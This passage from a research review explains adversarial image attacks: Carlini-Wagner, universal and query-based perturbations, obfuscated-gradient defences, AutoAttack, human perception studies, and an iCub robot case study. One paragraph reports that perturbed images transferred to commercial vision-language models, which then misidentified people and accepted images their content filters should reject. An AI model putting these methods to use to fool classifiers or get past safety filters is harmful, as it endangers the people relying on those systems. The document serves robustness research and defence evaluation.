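The first term keeps the change small. The second is zero once the network classifies the image as t. If the constant c is too low, the image hardly changes, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary, so the attack searches for a suitable c. It also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Cutting them off at these limits can leave the search stuck, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any v, and search over v.

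Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a convolutional network, classified correctly. For each photograph they picked a wrong class at random, and the attack made the network assign that class every time, with an average L2 change of 0.96. Spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input values, that is about half a brightness level each. Image files store only whole levels, so rounding could undo such an attack, and Carlini and Wagner adjusted individual pixels after rounding where necessary. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which often changes an image's class but rarely to a particular one. In the same test, it reached the chosen class for only 2% of images, even with different values of ε.

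### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, which is impractical against a camera that produces many frames a second. The algorithm in *Universal adversarial perturbations* builds one perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever adding v does not change a photograph's label, DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that would. The algorithm adds this change to v, projects v back into the budget, and continues until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the photographs.

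The 2016 experiments used 10,000 training photographs and an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness levels. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six convolutional networks was the target. These figures include photographs that the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite attack success rates. A perturbation computed from only 500 training photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

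Some of the perturbations also worked on other networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks, while one made for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. The attacker had little control over the new labels, since most altered photographs ended up in a few dominant classes. The perturbations could also change pixel values by up to ten levels, 2.5 times the limit of four now common in ImageNet tests.

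Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, apply one perturbation to every frame of a video, because separate perturbations for each frame tend to flicker. They attack Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each object and draws a box around it, to make the boxes disappear. Their algorithm averages the loss over the frames and favours simple patterns in the background. They report that the attack consistently removed boxes in surveillance footage. But the algorithm computes the perturbation from the clip's own frames, and an attacker does not have the frames that a moving robot is about to record.

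### Attacks without the weights

A transfer attack relies on a substitute model. If the substitute is a public network, the attacker does not need to interact with the target until the end of the attack.

In a query attack, the attacker learns from the target's outputs. If the four-value classifier returns its score, and raising the first value by 0.01 raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, then the first weight is 2. Three more queries give the other weights. Estimating a single gradient this way for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would take 150,528 queries, so practical methods test changes to many pixels at once. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that make the correct label less likely. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it step by step toward the original, checking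 that the label stays wrong.

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) combine queries with transfer. They query the target on the photograph under attack and 299 similar images, and train a small network to copy its outputs. They then attack this copy and test the resulting image on the target. If the attack fails, they add the image and the target's output to the training set, narrow the search region and retrain the copy.

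The method fooled both ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer, on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested, using about 490 queries per photograph on average. But the average L-infinity change was between 31 and 42 brightness levels, roughly eight to ten times the usual limit, so the experiment does not show that a few hundred queries are enough for a faint perturbation. Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that the method succeeds within a fixed number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the attack on the copy succeeds in every round, even as the search region shrinks.

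With 500 queries and a budget of 64 levels, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98% of the photographs but ViT-B on only 26%. The new method fooled ViT-B on every photograph with smaller average changes, so the 26% figure does not show that ViT-B is robust.

### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Newer designs still fail when they have not been trained to resist attacks. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) compares methods of transferring perturbations between convolutional networks and transformers. One method, ATT, computed perturbations on the small transformer ViT-S that fooled it every time. The same perturbations fooled two other transformers in 89% and 92% of cases and three convolutional networks in 78% to 85%. The paper's own attack still succeeded 65% of the time after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

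Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on several public versions of the image encoder CLIP, aiming to alter images so that a model would interpret them differently from a person. The altered images also fooled commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept images their content filters should reject, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

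Zhang and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several versions in private and use the best one. They also point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the model misidentifies the picture and its response follows from that error. Many newer robots use the same type of encoder, so an attacker may not need a copy of the robot's own model.

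More training data and larger models help against some image changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, including ResNet, ConvNeXt, Swin, CLIP and DINOv2, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The average attack success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data and by about 13 for each tenfold increase in model size. The best model, the largest DINOv2, still failed in 10.3% of cases. But the attacks were visible geometric masks, blur, noise and changes of artistic style, none of them computed against the particular model. These results are weak evidence about computed perturbations, and the success of the transfer attacks suggests that size alone does not stop them.

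### When the gradient is useless

Defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, is one of the clearest cases of a poor attack making a model look robust. During training, the network divides its class scores by a constant, such as 100, before turning them into probabilities. It skips this division when in use.

Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation makes the network's scores much larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The resulting probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, so attacks that rely on this gradient have no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores directly, and it succeeded on every image. On MNIST, it needed an average L2 change of 2.2, slightly more than the 1.76 needed against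 an ordinary network.

The four-value classifier shows how little such a defence achieves. If its designer multiplies the score by 1,000, the mug's score becomes 200. The loss is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, and its gradient is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so PGD would leave the image unchanged. But the classifier still gives the same answer as before for every image, and changing each value by just over 0.025 can still change its answer from mug to bowl.

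Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but seven of the defences relied on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers had set. They describe three ways a defence can hide the gradient, and a way around each.

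**Steps with no usable gradient.** Suppose a designer rounds each input of the four-value classifier to the nearest tenth. Very small changes to the mug image then don't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. The attacker still applies the rounding when computing the score, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gives the original direction, against the signs of w. With a budget of 0.06, the image becomes (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and scores −0.6. Rounding does help for this image, because it raises the smallest sufficient change from 0.025 to just over 0.05. But an attack that followed the true gradient would find no error at any budget.

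Some defences randomly resize or shift the image before classifying it, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. To attack them, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions of the image to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

Some defences "clean" an image before classifying it by running a network many times in a loop. A gradient passed back through so many steps can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged.

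Ordinary camera processing also includes rounding, cropping and compression. A robot's developers could therefore see an attack fail on their system and mistake a broken gradient for robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could replace the picture entirely.
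- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Designers of defences often carry out adaptive attacks badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked against them all. The paper concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one has to be fitted to the defence.

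In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published an automatic test called AutoAttack. They blamed many inflated results on PGD, because its users have to choose a step size and because its usual loss leads to vanishing gradients. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail:

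- **PGD with automatic steps.** The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far.
- **The same search with another loss.** This loss is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class, divided by another difference between the scores. If a designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the factor cancels out. The attack tries nine wrong classes for each image.
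- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest sufficient change, as DeepFool does, and also tries nine wrong classes. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts begin at a random point half as far from the original image as the best error found so far.
- **Square Attack.** With 5,000 queries per image, it can find errors that a useless gradient would hide, because it uses no gradient at all.

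Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They also compared the parts of their improved PGD on 43 of these models. The best version with a fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Choosing the step size automatically lowered it to 54.0%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 48.5%. The choice of loss mattered far more than the step size, which weakens the conjecture that PGD in its usual form is about as strong as any gradient attack, although models with useless gradients account for some of the difference.

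Weak attacks overstate some models' robustness more than others'. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had 56.1% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a more recent defended ImageNet model, ConvNeXt-L, had 61.7% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack, with pixel changes of up to four brightness levels in both cases. When a defence leaves the gradient usable, a careful PGD attack lowers accuracy nearly as much as the full AutoAttack suite.

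AutoAttack has become the standard for ranking defended models, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences, which is consistent with the warning from Tramèr and colleagues. A defence can defeat AutoAttack's four fixed attacks by accident, particularly if it uses randomness or an unusual processing step. A low AutoAttack score therefore proves that a model is fragile, because the attacks caused actual errors, but a high score needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

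### Exact pixels, single frames and no moving machine

In all these experiments, the attacker has exact control over the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so small that rounding to whole brightness levels could weaken them, and a camera's sensor noise alone can change pixel values by more than rounding does.

The photographs are also separate from one another. An attack can take seconds or minutes on a stored photograph, but a camera running at 30 frames a second allows only 33 milliseconds per frame. A perturbation computed for one view of a mug may fail on the next view, after the robot has moved closer. Recorded video reproduces some of these conditions, but it is not a closed loop, because the next frame is the same whether or not the detector has just missed a person.

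Success rates don't measure the consequences of errors. Athalye and colleagues note that it means little if an ImageNet network mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, so their ImageNet attacks had to produce a wrong class chosen at random. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the robot acts on a single classification, because one misclassified frame can make a gripper close on the wrong object.

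## Experiments on whether people notice the changes

Researchers usually assume that people can't see an adversarial perturbation and would give the altered image its original label. Experiments with human participants have tested whether people can see the change, whether it influences their judgement, and whether the original label is still correct.

### Seeing the change

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared photographs of faces with perturbed copies. They spotted the change 88.3% of the time when pixels could change by up to 16 brightness levels and 60.8% of the time when the limit was eight, but did no better than chance at four. Changes within the usual ImageNet limit of four levels may therefore be invisible even next to the original, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight is close to the threshold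 at which people notice.

Perturbations are harder to notice without the original image for comparison. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted a mix of clean and perturbed images. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images when the perturbation size was 16 levels and 27% when it was eight. They also wrongly flagged more of the clean images at eight levels, so they may have been guessing.

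A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. The researchers showed ten people 40 perturbed images, told them that half were clean, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures can be used to rank the attacks but not as detection rates. They still show that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

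Many papers use a formula instead of asking people whether they notice the changes. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average squared change with the full brightness range and is measured in decibels. A higher value means a smaller change. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025) treats a change as invisible above 40 decibels, while *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) uses 30. These thresholds correspond to typical changes of about 2.5 and 8 brightness levels. A perturbation that changes every value by four levels scores 36 decibels, so it counts as invisible only under the 30-decibel threshold. Because the formula averages over the whole picture, the 3D study's images passed its test even with some values changed by more than 50 levels.

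*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that its eight-level perturbations scored about the same on a measure of perceived difference as cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it. But the paper does not claim the changes are invisible, because a minority were noticeable on close inspection.

### Why a norm is a poor measure of visibility

Suppose a 224 × 224 photograph shows a dark wall next to one that is 200 brightness levels brighter, with a vertical edge between them. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels along the edge by 200 levels. The L-infinity norm of this change is 25 times the eight-level budget, and its L2 norm is about 20. A fine pattern that changes every value by eight levels has an L2 norm of only about 12. The shift is larger by both measures, but hardly anyone would notice it.

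*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-pixel shift to make the same point. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite error. Replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

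A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that human perception of small changes did not match any pixel norm, structural similarity, or distances between a network's internal features. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

People also accept some large changes more readily than others. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) asked viewers to choose between original and altered images, so 50% means no preference. When the researchers let an ordinary gradient attack change pixel values by up to about a third of the brightness range, viewers' preference for its images fell from 50% to 33%. For attacks that made changes of similar size to colours or textures, preference fell less, from 48% to 44% for colours and from 43% to 41% for textures.

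Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would solve the classification task.

### Influencing people's judgement

People can see a change and still recognise the image correctly, and a change can influence them without their noticing it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing. In one version, participants decided whether each image showed a cat or a dog. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the eye. They limited the perturbations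 to 32 levels, which they chose as large enough to notice but too small to change the class.

As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This left its strength unchanged but made it nearly harmless to networks. In the cat and dog version, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and group sizes, probably using the same data. They found that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66, meaning the average difference was about two thirds of the typical variation.

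To test whether the upright perturbation just covered important parts of the animal, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog", with a budget of 40 levels. People chose the attacker's class more often than chance. Concealment alone can't explain this result, but it may still have contributed to the errors in the main test. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

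The main experiments used budgets of 2 to 16 levels and had no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might have to say which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. People favoured the version the attacker had pushed toward that class, even at two levels, where the effect size was about 0.2. In the experiment that compared perturbations toward two different classes, they chose that version 52% of the time at two levels, compared with 85.3% for a network the attacker had not used. But participants made few errors when they had to classify a single image, even at 16 levels.

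Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Many of the images were conspicuous patterns or collages. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to the limited choice of answers and to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. This objection applies less to the paired-image experiments, because both pictures came from the same photograph and, in one test, people's choices changed with the class they had to look for.

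### When the correct label changes

The largest effects on people come from attacks on networks trained to resist perturbations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect, but those computed on a robust version of the same network, limited to an L2 norm of 30, changed about 90% of the answers. When the attacker aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

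A budget of 30 corresponds to changing every value by about 20 brightness levels. Gaziv and colleagues call it low because random noise of that size does not affect recognition, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But many faint patterns do not affect a robust network, so an attacker has to add features that people can recognise too. If a picture of a dog gains the visible features of a bird, a person who answers "bird" may not be wrong.

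The same problem can affect standard tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network with a budget of eight levels. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the images. An image counted as still fitting its original label if two of the four judges gave that label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

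Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all 10,000 attacked test images correctly, assuming they get every image right that the network does. The judgements came from three members of the research team, so they are weak evidence for an exact limit. The judges' accuracy on the unaltered versions also suggests that some of these tiny pictures were hard to recognise before the attack. Still, a network that scored 100% on this test would probably be giving some images their original labels after those labels had stopped fitting. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly but informally reports that eight-level attacks on a robust model often changed what people saw.

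Tramèr and colleagues looked for this reverse failure, in which a change within the budget alters the true class but not the model's prediction. They used MNIST digits and budgets of up to 0.4, or about 102 brightness levels. A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to fade out one stroke and draw another.

Their program took a digit, such as a 3, and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original to look as much like that image as it could within a set limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people judged the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With the limit set at 0.4, the program succeeded on 37%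 of its images and the researcher on 88%.

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's images. Its labels matched those of the human judges on only 63% of these images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even for images whose meaning had changed. Among the program's successful images at 0.4, an undefended network matched the new human label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks.

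These tests used a budget about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so they do not show that networks robust to changes of four levels on ImageNet have the same fault. L2 budgets carry a more general risk, because a small L2 change can completely cover a small object. Robots often see objects from far away, so they look small, and a model trained to ignore such changes might also ignore the object.

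### Whether robust models categorise as people do

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested images without a fixed limit on perturbation size. It used four ImageNet models, each trained to resist a different level of perturbation. For each pair of models, the researchers searched for images that the two would confidently assign to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They generated the images with BigGAN rather than altering photographs, adjusting 130 input values through an evolutionary search that kept the more promising candidates in each round. The final set had 1,008 images.

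Sixty people recruited online chose between the two classes for each image, without a time limit, and ten people judged each image. On images designed to make two of the four models disagree, the models matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer among the other participants matched the same individual answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the models remained near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer.

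The experiment's design partly explains the 50% figure. The two models always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four models had to be 50%. One model could still have been much more human-like than the others, but none was. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

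These results are consistent with the models' measured robustness, which covers only small changes to photographs. The search also selected extreme disagreements, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary scenes. But they mean that high robust accuracy is not evidence that a robot will categorise an unfamiliar object as its owner would.

### Does an attack need to be invisible?

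Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

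They also showed that a defence against small changes may give little protection against visible ones. The MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 had an accuracy of 0% when an attacker could freely alter the background around the digit. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, typically within six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagrees with it in the text itself. He argues that security depends less on how many inputs cause errors than on whether attackers can find those errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The best choice of model then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

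Defenders of small budgets reply that such budgets set a minimum test. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call this kind of robustness a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical, and argue that nobody can formally define similarity of meaning. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, describes this robustness as necessary but not sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that a precise limit on the attacker gives researchers a well-defined measure of robustness that they can in principle compute.

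The reply is sound, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, but it justifies small budgets only as a test for faults. It does not show that a classifier which passes the test would withstand likely attacks. It also requires a budget too small to change the correct label. A budget of four levels on ImageNet photographs probably qualifies, because it allows an L2 change of at most 6.1, and Gaziv and colleagues needed about 9 before even 10% of answers matched the attacker's chosen animal. A budget of eight levels on CIFAR-10 is sometimes too large.

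Whether a change to a robot's camera images is noticed also depends on who or what is checking them. Volunteers in a side-by-side test can compare the altered image with the original, but an operator watching a robot's video feed cannot, and many robots have no operator watching. A program that checks the frames may detect a change too faint for any person to see, or miss a sticker that would be obvious to a person.

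If nobody watches the feed, the people who might notice an attack are those near the robot, and they see the room, not the image. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody can detect from inputs that merely arouse no suspicion. The second standard fits this case better, because a poster can be in plain view as long as it seems to belong there. Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025) show in *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that a light bystanders don't see can also disrupt the recorded image. The light pulses rapidly, and the camera's shutter turns the pulses into a pattern across the picture. The fraction of time the light is on affects both the attack's success and how well it stays hidden, so the attacker has to balance the two.

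## A laboratory test of a humanoid robot's object recognition

The iCub is a child-sized research robot that learns to recognise objects when a person holds them up and names them. Melis and colleagues attacked its recognition system in 2017 and describe their work as the first to show that adversarial examples threaten robot vision based on deep learning. They used images that an iCub had recorded earlier, so no robot saw an altered object or acted on a wrong label.

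### How the iCub learns an object

*Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) describes the original system. A teacher moves an object in front of the robot and says its name. The robot locates the object by its motion, crops the picture around it and passes the crop to a public network with AlexNet's design, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet. In the version that Melis and colleagues attacked, the network's second-to-last layer turns each crop into 4,096 deep features, and a much simpler classifier uses these to choose a label. When the robot gets an object wrong, the teacher corrects it, which updates the simple classifier but not the network's weights.

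Limited computing power led to this design. Training a deep network takes a huge number of images and a lot of computation, but a robot that meets a new object has only a few seconds of video and should learn from it right away. The simple classifier needs 4,096 weights and a constant for each object, or about 115,000 parameters for 28 objects, compared with roughly 60 million in the network underneath. The method Pasquale and colleagues chose can also learn from new images one at a time without reprocessing the old ones.

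The system made many mistakes even without an attacker. With 28 objects, it labelled 66% to 68% of single images correctly when the training and test images came from the same day. A classifier trained on the second day's images labelled only 35% of the third day's images correctly. Pasquale and colleagues improved accuracy by having the robot report its most frequent label over the last few seconds, up to 50 frames. The attack test scored single images instead.

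### The attack

The any-error and chosen-error attacks work on the same difference between scores. If f_k is the simple classifier's score for object k, the difference is

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − highest score among the other objects.

Suppose an image of a detergent bottle scores 1.2 for "detergent", 0.3 for "cup" and −0.4 for "sponge". An attacker who wants any wrong answer sets k to "detergent" and has to lower Ω from 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 to below zero. An attacker who wants the answer "sponge" sets k to "sponge" and has to raise Ω from −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6 to above zero.

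Both versions use projected gradient descent with an L2 budget. Each step computes

x′ = Π(x + r × η × gradient of Ω(x)),

where Π is again the projection, η is the step size, and r is −1 for any error and +1 for a chosen one. The attack stops when Ω has almost stopped changing, which can be long after the label has changed. DeepFool stops at the first error, but this attack uses the available budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

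The gradient has to pass through the classifier and the network, and the chain rule of calculus splits it into two factors:

gradient of f_k with respect to the pixels = (change in f_k per feature) × (change in the features per pixel).

If raising one feature by 1 adds 0.5 to the "cup" score, and brightening one pixel value by one level raises that feature by 0.02, then brightening the pixel adds 0.01 to the score through that feature. By the chain rule, the pixel's total effect on the score is the sum of these contributions over all 4,096 features. For a linear classifier, the effect of each feature on the score is its weight, and standard deep-learning software computes the effect of each pixel on the features. If the classifier has no usable gradient, as with a decision tree, the attacker can train a smooth substitute for the classifier alone.

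### What happened to accuracy

The images show seven kinds of household object, such as cups, plates and sponges, with four examples of each kind. Melis and colleagues report about 20,000 images in total. The dataset's owners list about 1,600 images per object, or about 45,000 in all, on Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia's *iCubWorld* page, so the training and test sets may have about 20,000 images each. The attack test used the first 100 images of each object, which made 2,800 images for all 28 objects and 700 for an easier set with one object of each kind.

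The researchers compared a linear classifier with one based on a radial basis function, or RBF, which scores an image by how close its features are to those of the training images. Accuracy fell at a similar rate for both classifiers as the L2 budget increased from 0 to 250. Replacing the linear classifier with the nonlinear RBF classifier therefore gave little protection while both relied on the same features.

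These budgets look much larger than those in earlier sections because the pixel scale is different. A crop has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, no two crops can be more than √49,152, or about 222, apart. Melis and colleagues report a distance of 2,225.88, so their scale must run from 0 to 255. The table converts the reported distances for one detergent bottle that the attacker wanted the robot to call a cup, and the distance used in a separate test of the features.

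| L2 distance | Average change per value, if spread evenly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 levels | Used only to measure how far the features move |
| 100 | 0.45 levels | Still "detergent" |
| 250 | 1.1 levels | "Cup" |
| 290 | 1.3 levels | "Cup", described as the smallest change that evades detection |
| 2,226 | Confined to the bottle's label | "Cup" |

The entry for 290 is odd, since the bottle was already a "cup" at 250. It may be the distance needed to get past the defence as well as fool the classifier. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 290 becomes about 1.1, close to the average of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce chosen errors on ImageNet photographs. At least for this bottle, the robot's network was about as easy to fool as an ordinary image classifier.

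Biggio and Roli, who reprinted the pictures, say the changes become barely visible at a distance of 150 to 200 between the original and altered versions. This averages less than one level per pixel value, so the perturbation was probably stronger in some parts than in others.

The last row of the table shows the result for a simulated sticker. The attack could change only the pixels on the bottle's label, and it needed a distance nearly eight times as large, which made the change easier to see. Melis and colleagues did not print the sticker or show it to an iCub. They cite other researchers' experiments with printed images and patterned glasses as evidence that such attacks can work in the real world, but those experiments used different systems.

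### Refusing to answer

Melis and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the network unchanged and lets the classifier reject an image. An ordinary classifier always picks the object with the highest score, even if the image is unlike anything in its training data. The defended version picks an object only if the highest score is above zero. Otherwise, it treats the image as adversarial or as a new object, and the robot can ask its teacher for the label.

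The rule relies on the RBF classifier, whose scores fall as an image's features move away from the training data. In a simplified version, the score for each object is exp(−d²) − 0.5, where d is the distance from the image's features to the nearest training example of that object. Four images show how the rule behaves:

- An honest picture of a sponge is 0.5 from the nearest sponge and scores 0.78 − 0.5 = 0.28. The classifier accepts it.
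- An altered cup is 3 from the nearest cup and 2 from the nearest sponge. Its scores are −0.50 for "cup" and −0.48 for "sponge". An ordinary classifier would answer "sponge", but the defended one rejects the image.
- A more heavily altered cup is 0.5 from the nearest sponge. It scores 0.28 for "sponge", exactly like the honest sponge, and the classifier accepts it.
- An honest sponge seen from an unusual angle is 1 from the nearest training example and scores 0.37 − 0.5 = −0.13. The classifier rejects it.

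Subtracting 0.8 instead of 0.5 would reject the heavily altered image of the cup but also the ordinary image of the sponge, and no threshold can separate two images with the same features.

In the iCub test, the defended classifier's accuracy fell more slowly than the others' in most cases. Small perturbations moved images away from their own class but left them in empty regions of feature space, where the defended classifier rejected them. When larger perturbations were allowed, the attack moved images among the training examples of another object. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the iCub paper, later described the same results more cautiously, writing that rejection works only for small perturbations. They add that an image's features can match those of the target object even when the image looks nothing like it.

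Melis and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which made each object's classifier reject five percentage points more of the images of its own object. This improved security significantly, but the robot rejected more unaltered images. If the robot has a patient teacher, asking an extra question does little harm. A robot working alone may have to stop, in which case an attacker could disrupt it by causing rejections instead of wrong labels.

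### Whether the attack took account of the defence

The attack was partly adapted to the defence. It had full access to the model, and it raised the wrong object's score relative to the others, which tends to move an image out of the region the classifier rejects. But its objective did not include the rejection threshold, so when only small perturbations were allowed, it could use all of the allowed change to produce an image the classifier would reject.

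The defended classifier's accuracy rose at first as the budget grew. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change, including no change. Melis and colleagues suggest that even slight changes move images far from the training data, but that does not explain why an attacker would choose changes that help the robot.

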